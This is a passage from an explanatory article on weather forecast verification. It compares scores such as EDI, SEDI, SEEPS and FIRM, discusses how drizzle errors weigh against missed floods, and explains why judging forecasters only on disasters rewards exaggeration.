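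Ferro and Stephenson replaced the EDS with two scores that use only the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. The *extremal dependence index* is

EDI = (ln F − ln H)/(ln F + ln H).

The *symmetric extremal dependence index* is

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]/[ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)].

The SEDI is symmetric, so swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" does not change it. For recalibrated forecasts, the EDI and SEDI approach the same limit as the EDS when events become rare. Both lie between −1 and 1, and in large samples both are zero for random forecasts, however often the forecaster guesses "yes". They rise with the hit rate and fall with the false alarm rate, which makes them harder to manipulate than the EDS. In the example with two base rates, the EDI stays at 0.67 and the SEDI at 0.71.

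For Finley, H = 28/51 = 0.549 and F = 72/2,752 = 0.0262, so ln H = −0.600 and ln F = −3.643. His EDI is

(−3.643 + 0.600)/(−3.643 − 0.600) = 0.72.

The SEDI also uses ln(1 − H) = −0.796 and ln(1 − F) = −0.027, and equals 0.75. The next table shows how the 1,000 extra warnings change each score.

| Score | Finley's forecasts | With 1,000 more warnings |
|---|---|---|
| EDS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| EDI | 0.72 | 0.88 |
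| SEDI | 0.753 | 0.750 |
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Heidke | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The EDI rises considerably and the SEDI hardly changes, so the two indices can lead to different conclusions about forecasts with many more warnings than events. The EDI's rise reflects some skill, since the extra warnings catch more tornadoes than random ones would. If Finley had issued 1,000 extra warnings at random, he would have caught about eight or nine more tornadoes and his EDI would have fallen to about 0.48.

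Strictly, neither index should be applied to Finley's table. Ferro and Stephenson require forecasts to be recalibrated first, and Finley issued about twice as many warnings as there were tornadoes. Recalibrating them would mean keeping only his 51 most confident warnings, which can't be identified because he recorded only yes or no.

### What the indices leave out

An EDI of k means that the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F are related by H = F^x, where x = (1 − k)/(1 + k). The index measures how slowly the hit rate falls as the false alarm rate falls. If the false alarm rate falls to a tenth of its value, the hit rate falls by 44% when k = 0.6 and by 68% when k = 0.33.

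Every combination of H and F on this curve gets the same score. A forecaster with 35 hits and 275 false alarms would have the same EDI as Finley, 0.72. Ferro and Stephenson intended this, because they want an index that describes the forecasting system and stays the same when the forecaster changes the threshold for warning. But the choice of threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so a forecaster can't use the EDI to decide whether seven more hits are worth 203 more false alarms.

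Scoring a particular table with the indices does imply a weight for misses. Near Finley's results, a miss lowers the EDI about as much as 16 false alarms do, and the SEDI about as much as 18. These weights come only from the logarithms in the formulas.

Because recalibration makes misses and false alarms equally numerous, a weather service that deliberately overforecasts tornadoes is scored on warnings it never issued. This may be fair when comparing two computer models whose output forecasters will adjust anyway, but the score is a poor measure of how good the public warnings were.

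Scores that fall as events become rarer partly reflect a real loss of usefulness, which a stable index can hide. When warnings are as numerous as events, the hit rate H is also the share of warnings that come true, so acting on them is better than never protecting only if the user's cost-loss ratio is below H. The strong system's EDI stays between 0.60 and 0.68 across the four thresholds, but its warnings help users with ratios up to 0.56 at the lowest threshold and only up to 0.10 at the highest. In his 2025 analysis of losses, Stephenson concluded from the same fall in the hit rate that forecasters should hardly ever warn of the rarest events.

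The limit of the indices also does not depend on κ, which sets the level of the hit rate. Suppose one system has a hit rate of 0.3s^0.2 and another has s^0.4. The first has the better limit, but it catches fewer events until the base rate drops below about 1 in 400. Ferro therefore recommends estimating both κ and δ. With both, one can also predict the whole table for events rarer than any in the record, provided the same pattern continues.

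The indices don't make up for a lack of data either. Suppose a city has ten years of daily forecasts for a type of storm that strikes about once a year. After recalibration, there are 4 hits, 6 false alarms, 6 misses and 3,634 correct rejections. The EDI is 0.75, and Ferro and Stephenson's formula gives a standard error of 0.10, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.95. A rival system that caught only two of the ten storms would score 0.58, which is inside this interval. The formula is only approximate with so few hits, and it assumes the storms are independent.

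### Which scores do weather agencies use?

The World Meteorological Organization has recommended using several scores together. Its *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014) covers the hit rate, the false alarm ratio, the ratio of warnings to events, and the Gilbert, Heidke and Peirce scores. It also covers the EDI and another successor to the EDS, but notes that forecasters still need experience to interpret their values. It no longer recommends the EDS and describes the SEDI as unnecessary in practice.

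WMO's worked example covers 131 days of forecasts, between November 2008 and March 2009, of whether more than 50 mm of rain would fall in Botswana. The forecasts produced 20 hits, 4 false alarms, 23 misses and 84 correct rejections. The Peirce score was 0.42, the EDI 0.61 and the EDS only 0.18. WMO attributes the low EDS to the rarity of the event, but this seems to be backwards. Heavy rain fell on a third of the days, and with the same hit rate the EDS would have been higher if heavy rain had been rarer.

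At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson also applied the SEDI to forecasts of temperature, wind and rain in Europe, in *Verification of extreme weather events* (2014). They found that the forecasts had improved more over the previous decade for values above the 98th percentile than for those above the 50th or 80th. Because they had recalibrated the forecasts so that misses equalled false alarms, they described the results as "potential rather than actual skill". To include the costs of errors, they also calculated the relative economic value, which does not require this recalibration.

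Even this study did not cover very rare events, since a day above the 98th percentile comes about once every 50 days. Magnusson and colleagues pooled data from more than a thousand weather stations, but judged they had too few cases for robust results at higher thresholds. For events that happen once in several years, they recommended studying each case individually.

ECMWF's main scores for severe weather are now different ones. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, list two:

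- The error in the predicted position of tropical cyclones three days ahead, which had fallen to slightly below 150 km.
- The *ROC area* for forecasts of strong wind, based on an index of how unusual the forecast is for the place and season.

The ROC area is the area under a plot of the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible warning threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast index than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 means no skill and 1 means perfect discrimination. Like the EDI, it requires no choice of threshold and includes no costs. ECMWF counts wind as extreme if it exceeds the station's 95th percentile, which happens far more often than a catastrophe. In 2026 ECMWF still referred readers to this evaluation for its full annual results.

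### Does skill at rare events have to fade?

The way a forecasting system is built also affects how quickly it gets worse at predicting rarer events. *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) compares two ways of training neural networks to predict strong winds and heavy rain one to six hours ahead in southeastern France. One network was a classifier that learned only whether each past observation had crossed a threshold, so each threshold needed a new classifier. The other learned from the measured values and predicted a full probability distribution, which gives the chance of crossing any threshold. Both had the same inputs and almost the same architecture.

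The classifier has a disadvantage with rare events. If wind exceeds the threshold 0.2% of the time, only two in every thousand training examples are positive, and wind just below the threshold gets the same label as a calm day. In a simplified mathematical model, Baggio and Muzy show that the ratio of the distribution network's error to the classifier's eventually shrinks in proportion to s ln(1/s), where s is the base rate. Going from a base rate of 1% to 0.1% cuts this ratio by a factor of nearly seven.

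The French data showed the same tendency. These are the ROC areas for forecasts six hours ahead:

| Event | Base rate | Classifier | Distribution network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wind | 5% | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| Strong wind | 0.5% | 0.955 | 0.969 |
| Heavy rain | about 4% | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| Heavy rain | about 0.4% | 0.872 | 0.941 |

The Brier skill score, measured against the long-term average, fell for both networks as events became rarer. It fell faster for the classifier, which did worse than the long-term average when forecasting the rarest rain six hours ahead, while the distribution network still did better.

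The Peirce score behaved differently. For wind, the distribution network's score rose steadily as events became rarer, while the classifier's eventually dropped sharply. For rain, the distribution network's score stayed at about 0.85 for forecasts one hour ahead and 0.75 for forecasts six hours ahead, while the classifier's again declined. Baggio and Muzy suggest that the weather data may be more useful for predicting whether it will rain than whether the rain will be extreme.

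These results call for caution because the data cover only three years and even the rarest events occurred about 0.2% of the time, or some 17 hours a year. The distribution network also depends on an assumed family of distributions. Three families gave similar results for rain, but one with the wrong tail could do badly at thresholds that the data hardly reach.

The Peirce score can stay steady or rise as events become rarer if the number of warnings per event grows. Stephenson and colleagues found that the score falls to zero, but they kept the ratio of warnings to events fixed. The warning threshold that maximises the score is the base rate, so the number of warnings per event can grow as the base rate falls. At a base rate of 0.4%, a Peirce score of 0.85 can come from a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which means about 25 false alarms for every event.

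Stephenson and colleagues consider a system unrealistic if its warnings per event grow without limit as events become rarer, and say forecasters should recalibrate or redesign it. But if the rarer events do much more damage, the extra warnings may be worthwhile, and recalibrating to remove them would hide the system's most useful forecasts.

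## Does forecasting slight drizzle on a sunny day count as an error?

It depends on what the forecaster predicted. If no measurable rain falls, "drizzle tomorrow" is a false alarm, and a forecast of 0.2 mm is wrong by 0.2 mm, about the smallest amount observers record. One dry day does not refute "a 20% chance of drizzle". The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists different verification methods for worded forecasts, amounts and probabilities.

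Small errors matter when judging forecasts of rare disasters because there are so many of them. A forecaster might wrongly predict drizzle 60 times a year and miss one flood in ten years. If every wrong forecast counts equally, the missed flood is one of about 600 errors.

### How much rain counts as rain?

The World Meteorological Organization tells observers to read daily rainfall to the nearest 0.2 mm, or 0.1 mm if they can. It calls anything below 0.1 mm a "trace", or below 0.2 mm in the United States. *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP* (Rodwell, Richardson and Hewson, 2010) quotes these rules and treats 0.2 mm or less as dry, because observers could record 0.16 mm as 0.2 mm in some countries and as a trace in others. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, sets the limit at 0.25 mm a day. Under either limit, a forecast of 0.2 mm on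 a sunny day counts as a correct forecast of dry weather.

Measures of numerical error need no such limit. Squared error, a common one, gives a penalty of 0.04 for forecasting 0.2 mm on a dry day and 2,500 for forecasting no rain on a day with 50 mm. The second penalty is 62,500 times the first.

### Should verifiers excuse small errors?

One argument for counting every false drizzle forecast is that small errors can recur. A European Centre forecast for 16 December 2008, made four days ahead, predicted drizzle over large parts of northern Europe where stations then recorded 0.0 mm. The error probably caused few people much inconvenience, but a model that keeps producing drizzle in dry air has something wrong with its physics. Rodwell and colleagues add that the boundary between wet and dry areas matters physically, because condensing water releases heat, which can strengthen the weather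 that produced it.

Strict counting also keeps forecasters honest. If verifiers ignored false drizzle, a forecaster could say "drizzle" whenever in doubt and never be badly wrong.

The argument for grading errors by size is that a false drizzle forecast harms almost nobody, while a missed flood can kill people. Someone might carry an umbrella for nothing or dry the washing indoors, and a house painter might lose a day's work. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, also favoured treating near misses more leniently in some contexts.

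Strict counting, which treats a forecast of slight drizzle on a sunny day as an error, seems better for finding faults in a weather model. It is a poor way to judge a flood warning service, because the many drizzle errors would outweigh the floods in the score.

### The wet bias

Forecasts of a small chance of rain can also be consistently wrong. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compares the American broadcaster's forecasts with the rain that fell at 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. If the true chance had been 20% and the days independent, the figure would have been between 18.5% and 21.5% in 99 samples out of 100. Same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were reliable.

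This exaggeration of small chances is called the *wet bias*. Bickel and Kim counted less than 0.01 inches (0.25 mm) as no rain, and for same-day forecasts they ignored rain that fell before they collected the forecast. Both choices lower the share of days counted as wet, but they seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Day-ahead forecasts of a 10% or 20% chance of rain were also unreliable.

A popular and plausible explanation is that broadcasters exaggerate the chance of rain because viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. The rainfall figures can't show anyone's motives, though, and Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias could be a by-product of the forecasting software. The Weather Channel's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probability to match.

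Bickel, Floehr and Kim checked almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010 in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* and found that other forecasters were biased in different directions. The Weather Channel's day-ahead forecasts were too high on average, by 3.2 percentage points from October to March and 0.6 points from April to September. The National Weather Service's were too low, by 1.7 and 3.0 points in the same periods, partly because it left small chances blank and the researchers counted the blanks as 0%.

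Exaggerating small chances doesn't help people who take the forecasts at face value. If the forecast is 20% and the true chance is 5.5%, the exaggeration changes only the decisions of people with cost-loss ratios between 0.055 and 0.20, who then pay more for protection than it is worth to them.

Exaggerating the chance of rain could still help people who underestimate how bad it would be to get soaked, or who ignore any chance below 20%. But a broadcaster can't tell who these people are, and it misleads everyone who uses the number properly.

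### Rewarding correct forecasts of rare weather

Graded scores for forecasts given in words use several categories, such as dry, light rain and heavy rain, and give each combination of forecast and outcome its own value. The simplest method penalises an error by the number of steps from the forecast category to the observed one. Gandin and Murphy objected in 1992 that this encourages forecasters to choose the middle category too often, because it is never far from the outcome.

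They proposed a family of scores that meet these conditions:

- Perfect forecasts have an expected score of 1.
- Giving the same forecast every time, or guessing at random, has an expected score of 0. Meteorologists call a score with this property *equitable*.
- Forecasting dry weather when heavy rain falls gets the same score as forecasting heavy rain when it stays dry, and likewise for every other pair of categories.
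- Larger errors get lower scores than smaller ones.

A score can meet these conditions for both perfect and constant forecasts only if it gives more points for correct forecasts of rare categories than for correct forecasts of common ones. Otherwise, someone who always predicted the most common category would score too well.

Gerrity found a simple way to construct such a score, also in 1992, by averaging several Peirce scores. Take a place where 80% of days are dry, 13.3% have light rain and 6.7% have heavy rain. One Peirce score asks only whether it will rain. A correct "no" earns 0.25, a correct "yes" earns 4, and either error earns −1. The other asks whether it will rain heavily. A correct "no" earns 0.07, a correct "yes" earns 14, and either error again earns −1. If someone forecasts light rain and the day is dry, the forecast is wrong on the first question and right on the second, so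 it scores (−1 + 0.07)/2, or −0.46. The full set of scores is:

| Forecast | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | 0.16 | −0.46 | −1 |
| **Light rain** | −0.46 | 2.04 | 1.5 |
| **Heavy rain** | −1 | 1.5 | 9 |

In this table, the worst miss loses a forecaster more points than the worst false alarm, although both score −1. A forecaster who says "dry" before heavy rain scores −1 instead of the 9 points for a correct forecast, a loss of 10 points. One who says "heavy rain" before a dry day scores −1 instead of 0.16, a loss of 1.16 points. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) shows that symmetrical tables can hide unequal incentives in this way.

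### SEEPS

Rodwell and colleagues designed the SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space) score for checking rain forecasts every day. According to *WeatherBench 2*, the European Centre and the World Meteorological Organization adopted it for their routine checks of rainfall amounts.

SEEPS uses the categories dry, light and heavy. The boundary between light and heavy depends on the place and the month, and is usually set so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. Let p₁ be the share of dry days and p₃ the share of days with heavy rain. The penalties are:

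| Forecast | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | 0 | 1/[2(1 − p₁)] | 1/(2p₃) + 1/[2(1 − p₁)] |
| **Light rain** | 1/(2p₁) | 0 | 1/(2p₃) |
| **Heavy rain** | 1/(2p₁) + 1/[2(1 − p₃)] | 1/[2(1 − p₃)] | 0 |

In a place that is dry 80% of the time, p₁ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.2/3, or about 0.067. A drizzle forecast on a dry day gets a penalty of 1/1.6 = 0.625. A dry forecast on a day with heavy rain gets a penalty of 7.5 + 2.5 = 10, equal to that of 16 false drizzle forecasts.

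These penalties equal the points a forecast would lose under the Gerrity score relative to a correct forecast. But perfect forecasts always have a SEEPS penalty of 0, while their Gerrity score depends on how many rainy days there happened to be, so SEEPS is steadier when forecasts are good.

SEEPS gives no credit for forecasting drizzle every day. In the same place, someone who does this has an expected penalty of 1, and so does someone who forecasts dry weather every day, even though the first is right on 13% of days and the second on 80%.

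But how much a false drizzle forecast counts depends on the climate. The last column shows how many such forecasts count as much as one forecast of dry weather on a day with heavy rain.

| Share of dry days | Light forecast, dry day | Dry forecast, heavy rain | False drizzles per missed heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.00 | 2.22 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.625 | 10.00 | 16 |
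| 85% | 0.59 | 13.33 | 23 |

In Baoshan, China, about 10% of July days are dry. SEEPS penalises a false drizzle forecast there more than twice as heavily as a failure to forecast heavy rain. This may help researchers find out whether a model can recognise a dry day in a wet month, but the weights don't reflect harm. Like those in the Peirce score, they depend only on how often each kind of weather occurs.

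SEEPS doesn't distinguish heavy rain from catastrophic rain either. In most of Europe its "heavy" category starts between 3 and 10 mm a day, so a forecast that misses 12 mm gets the same penalty as one that misses 300 mm. The false drizzle of December 2008 gave the European Centre one of its worst average scores for Europe that year. Another poor score came on 23 August, when up to 57 mm fell in north-eastern Europe where the forecast had less than 5 mm.

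Rodwell and colleagues wanted a stable measure of everyday performance and considered extreme rain too rare to provide one. For the same reason, they left out places where more than 85% of days are dry, so their measure excludes flash floods in deserts.

A forecaster who wants a good SEEPS score also has to make different forecasts in different climates, even when the chances of rain are the same. Taggart and Loveday give an example in which the chance of a dry day is 40%, of light rain 50% and of heavy rain 10%. The forecast with the best expected score is "dry" in a place where 30% of days are dry, "light" where 50% are dry, and "heavy" where 80% are dry. A reader in the driest place who sees "heavy rain" can't tell that the chance of it is only 10% without knowing the local climate and how the forecaster chose the category.

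The example shows that a model could improve its SEEPS score by producing too much rain in dry regions and too little in wet ones. This casts doubt on Rodwell and colleagues' argument that equitable scores discourage biased forecasts. Taggart and Loveday also ran simulations to test whether equitable scores lead forecasters to predict each category as often as it is observed. When uncertainty was high, forecasters seeking the best score chose the middle category too rarely, whereas Gandin and Murphy had worried that they would choose it too often.

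### FIRM

People who design warning services can avoid these problems by choosing the weights themselves. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, offer a method for this called FIRM, for "fixed risk multicategorical". The designers choose:

- the thresholds between warning levels, such as 50 mm and 100 mm of rain;
- a weight w for each threshold, showing how important it is to be on the correct side of it;
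- a number α between 0 and 1, which makes one miss worth α/(1 − α) false alarms.

If rain exceeds a threshold and the forecast did not, the penalty is αw. If the forecast exceeded it and the rain did not, the penalty is (1 − α)w. The total penalty is the sum over all the thresholds. With weights of 1 and 4 and α = 0.75, so that one miss is worth three false alarms, the penalties are:

| Forecast | Up to 50 mm falls | 50–100 mm | Over 100 mm |
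|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| **Heavy rain** | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| **Very heavy rain** | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

In the cost-loss model, α is 1 − r. In any climate, a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the highest warning level with more than a 25% chance of being reached. Forecasters also know the penalty for each error before they issue the warning.

Annual targets can give forecasters a reason to change how readily they issue warnings. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims for a hit rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40% in its fire weather warnings. Taggart and colleagues point out that if a region nears the end of the year with a comfortable hit rate but too many false alarms, its forecasters could meet both targets by warning only when a fire weather event is nearly certain.

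They tested FIRM on two years of rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. One set came from an automated system and the other was the Bureau's official forecast, which meteorologists edit by hand. More than 50 mm of rain fell on 524 occasions. The official forecasts gave no warning on 178 of them, and the automated forecasts gave none on 296. But the official forecasts also led to 531 false alarms, where 50 mm or less fell after a warning, compared with 205 for the automated system.

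When one miss counted as much as three false alarms, the two systems' total penalties were almost equal, and the difference was not statistically significant. With the same warnings and threshold weights, the official forecasts would have the lower penalty if one miss counted as much as more than about 3.2 false alarms. Anyone choosing between the two systems would therefore have to decide quite carefully how much weight to give a miss.

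FIRM can also reduce the penalty for near misses. The designers choose a distance a, and any error within that distance of the threshold gets a smaller penalty. For a threshold θ and rainfall y, the penalty for a miss becomes

αw × min(y − θ, a),

and a false alarm gets (1 − α)w × min(θ − y, a). With a threshold of 50 mm and a distance of 10 mm, failing to warn of 52 mm gets a fifth of the full penalty, and failing to warn of 60 mm or more gets all of it.

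The discount also changes when forecasters should warn. Taggart and colleagues describe a day with only a 30% chance of rain but a possibility of heavy falls, averaging 20 mm if it rains. The chance of more than 10 mm is 18%, so with α = 0.75 and no discount, a forecaster should not warn of it. If a is infinite, the penalty keeps growing with the distance from the threshold. The expected penalty is then 2.7w for staying silent and 1.9w for warning, so the forecaster should warn. A large a therefore reduces the penalty for near misses and also makes the score depend on how bad the worst outcomes are.

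Designers can still choose poor weights. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) reports that the Bureau decided to penalise misses and false alarms equally for Australian heatwave forecasts. This implies that forecasters should predict a heatwave level for a district only if it has at least an even chance of being reached. Equal penalties might suit a routine service, but they would be hard to defend if missed heatwaves killed people whom a warning could have saved.

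FIRM also uses the same α for every level. Raising the weight of the top level increases the penalties for misses and false alarms by the same factor, so the forecaster still needs a 25% chance before issuing the highest warning. For a flood that could destroy a town, 25% may be far too high. Taggart and colleagues advise against using a different α for each level of a public warning, and suggest separate warning products instead. One for catastrophic floods could use α = 0.98, so forecasters would warn whenever the chance was above 2%.

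### Thirty false drizzles and one missed storm

Suppose two forecasters work in a place where 80% of days are dry. The first predicts 1 mm of drizzle on 30 days that turn out dry, but correctly forecasts a storm that brings 120 mm of rain. The second gets all the dry days right but predicts no rain on the day of the storm. On every other day they make the same forecasts. The table shows their penalties under several methods. The FIRM rows use α = 0.75, with a weight of 1 at 50 mm and 4 at 100 mm.

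| Method | 30 false drizzles | One missed storm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong forecasts | 30 | 1 |
| Total error in mm | 30 | 120 |
| Squared error | 30 | 14,400 |
| SEEPS | 18.75 | 10 |
| FIRM, warning levels only | 0 | 3.75 |
| FIRM, with a drizzle threshold of weight 1 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| FIRM, with a drizzle threshold of weight 0.01 | 0.075 | 3.76 |

SEEPS treats 16 false forecasts of drizzle as equal to one missed storm, so it ranks the forecaster who missed the storm above the one who falsely forecast drizzle 30 times. FIRM ignores drizzle if its lowest threshold is 50 mm. Adding a threshold at 0.2 mm makes drizzle count, but the ranking then depends on the weight given to that threshold. With a weight of 1, a missed storm counts as much as 18 false forecasts of drizzle. With a weight of 0.01, it counts as much as about 1,500, which seems closer to how most people would weigh a flooded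 house against carrying an umbrella unnecessarily.

If the storm had brought 400 mm instead of 120 mm, SEEPS and the undiscounted versions of FIRM would have given the same penalties. A service that wants to distinguish a catastrophe from an ordinary storm needs more thresholds or a large value of a. With warning levels at 50 and 100 mm and an infinite a, the penalty for a missed storm rises from 112.5 at 120 mm to 1,162.5 at 400 mm.

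Total error and squared error also give larger storms more weight, but the designer can't choose how much. Under squared error, a missed storm of 120 mm counts as much as 14,400 false forecasts of 1 mm. Taggart and Loveday note that critics dislike squared error because a few extreme events can dominate the results.

### The right storm in the wrong place

If a forecaster predicts the size of a storm correctly but puts it in the wrong town, the forecast is a false alarm in one town and a miss in the other. One location error therefore counts twice, which is called the *double penalty*. *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations to Generate Accurate Precipitation* (2026) says that the double penalty excessively penalises forecasts that are good apart from a slight displacement.

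For example, 50 mm of rain falls on one of ten towns and the other nine stay dry. Three forecasters have the following penalties:

| Forecast | Squared error | SEEPS (80% dry days) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm in the next town | 5,000 | 11.2 |
| No rain anywhere | 2,500 | 10.0 |
| 5 mm in all ten towns | 2,250 | 13.1 |

The SEEPS column counts 5 mm as light rain and 50 mm as heavy rain. Squared error gives the worst score to the only forecaster who predicted a storm, and the best to the one who predicted a little rain everywhere. *Investigating the use of terrain-following coordinates in AI-driven precipitation forecasts* (2025) leaves out squared error because it favours such "blurry" forecasts and could give AI models an unfair advantage. SEEPS penalises the blurry forecast most in this example, but it still gives a better score to the forecaster who predicted no storm than to the one who put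 it in the next town. North and Mittermaier (2019), in *Use of a satellite climatology to assess forecasts of daily precipitation accumulations*, warn that double penalties are likely when verifiers compare high-resolution forecasts with observations from individual weather stations.

*Neighbourhood verification* reduces the problem by comparing areas instead of single points. Curtis's counting of adjacent districts in 1887 was a simple form of it. A common modern version is the *fractions skill score*. It works as follows:

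1. Divide the map into squares, and mark those where the forecast and the observed rain exceed a threshold.
2. Around each square, draw a larger window and calculate the share of marked squares inside it, once for the forecast and once for the observations.
3. Add up the squared differences between the two shares, and divide by the total there would have been if the forecast and observed areas had not overlapped at all.
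4. Subtract the result from 1.

Suppose a storm hits one square in a long row and the forecaster put it in the next square. With windows of one square, the forecast scores 0. With windows of three squares, the forecast and observed shares are each one third in three windows. They have two of those windows in common, so they differ in only two windows, and the squared differences add up to 2/9. The sum would be 6/9 if they had no windows in common, so the score is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. A forecast of no storm scores 0 with either window size.

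The verifier has to decide how wide the window should be. A regional official sending out rescue boats may not mind if the storm is 20 km from where the forecaster put it, because the boats can move. For a town below a steep valley, a 20 km shift can determine whether it floods or stays dry. A window wide enough to suit the official would count some warnings as correct even though they were wrong for the town.

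Errors of timing raise the same problem, and a verifier can treat them the same way, by accepting storms that arrive within a few hours of the forecast time. But the window should usually extend further after the forecast time than before it, because people have extra time to leave if a flood comes three hours late, but may still be at home if it comes three hours early.

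## Why not judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened?

If flood forecasters were judged only on the days when a flood came, someone who predicted a flood every day would have a perfect record, because nobody would count the false alarms on all the other days. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how this leaves forecasters to choose between stating what they believe and exaggerating to look good when disaster strikes.

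The public often judges forecasters only on the disasters that happened. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in a trial over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

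### How exaggeration can win

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance came from something that a good forecaster could know in advance, and the rest was chance. They compared three forecasters:

- The *perfect* forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it.
- The *unconditional* forecaster always forecasts the long-run average of 0.
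- The *extremist* knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Overall, the extremist's average error is about four times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist does best on the highest outcomes. The same reversal happened when the forecasters gave full probability distributions instead of single numbers.

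When the perfect forecaster in this simulation predicts 1, the outcomes average 1, so the forecasts aren't too cautious. They seem too low for extreme outcomes because most very high outcomes owe a lot to luck. On average, the perfect forecast is a third of the eventual outcome. It averages 0.5 before an outcome of 1.5 and 1 before an outcome of 3, so the apparent underestimate grows from 1 to 2. A fair test of bias therefore groups cases by forecast rather than by outcome.

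The problem is worst when outcomes depend heavily on chance. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes more predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best even when judged only on the highest outcomes. They suggest that economic and earthquake forecasts are among the most vulnerable.

Some evidence suggests that real forecasters behave like the extremist. Lerch and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang of economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey, in which those who better predicted extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Denrell and Fang argued that correctly predicting a rare, extreme event is a sign of poor judgement. Philip Tetlock similarly found in a 2005 study of political experts that those who got more media attention were less accurate.

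### Why extra penalties on disaster days fail

A less drastic approach would be to score every day but multiply the penalty on flood days by 20. This also rewards exaggeration.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a flood is q and announces p. If w is the weight on flood days, the expected Brier penalty is

wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary expected penalty for someone who believes that the chance is

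wq/(wq + 1 − q).

The Brier score is proper, so that person would get the best expected score by announcing this number. The weighted score therefore gives the first forecaster a reason to announce it too. With q = 2% and w = 20, this number is 0.4/1.38, or 29%.

| Announced chance of a flood | Ordinary Brier penalty | Flood days count 20 times | Only flood days count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (honest) | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
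| 29% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

Scoring only flood days is the extreme case of weighting, because it gives all other days a weight of zero. A forecaster then gets the best score by always announcing a 100% chance of flooding, whatever they believe.

Gneiting and Ranjan showed in 2011 that the same argument works for any proper score and any weight that varies with the outcome. If forecasters give a probability distribution for rainfall and are scored only on days with more than 100 mm, they score best by forecasting as if they already knew that more than 100 mm would fall.

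Selecting cases by the forecast, or by both forecast and outcome, doesn't solve the problem. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two systems, A and B. Each gives the average rainfall expected in a given hour, and B's staff see A's forecast first. The agency wants to compare the systems' squared errors in heavy rain, defined as at least 20 mm.

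| Hours the agency scores | How to exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| At least 20 mm fell | B forecasts what it would expect if heavy rain were certain |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B raises its forecast to 20 mm when it expects that to beat A's forecast |
| At least 20 mm fell, or A or B forecast it | B does the same, and otherwise raises low forecasts to 19.9 mm |
| A forecast at least 20 mm | A never forecasts more than 19.9 mm, so the agency has nothing to score |

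People use scores to choose between computer models and adjust them, so a bad scoring rule can favour a model that exaggerates the risk, even though models don't deliberately game a test.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The remedy is to score every case and put the extra weight somewhere that doesn't depend on the outcome. The usual method starts from the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which evaluates forecasts of a quantity such as temperature. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and let y be the temperature that occurs. Then

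CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier penalty for a yes-or-no forecast of whether the temperature will stay at or below z. The CRPS adds up these penalties over every possible threshold. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

Gneiting and Ranjan's *threshold-weighted CRPS* gives each threshold a weight w(z) of zero or more:

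twCRPS = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The score remains proper because the verifier chooses these weights in advance. An honest forecaster minimises the expected Brier penalty at each threshold, and so also minimises the expected weighted total.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a place where the record temperature is 40 °C and the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The table adds a cooler forecast with a mean of 36 °C. Its last column counts only thresholds above 40 °C, with a weight of 1 each.

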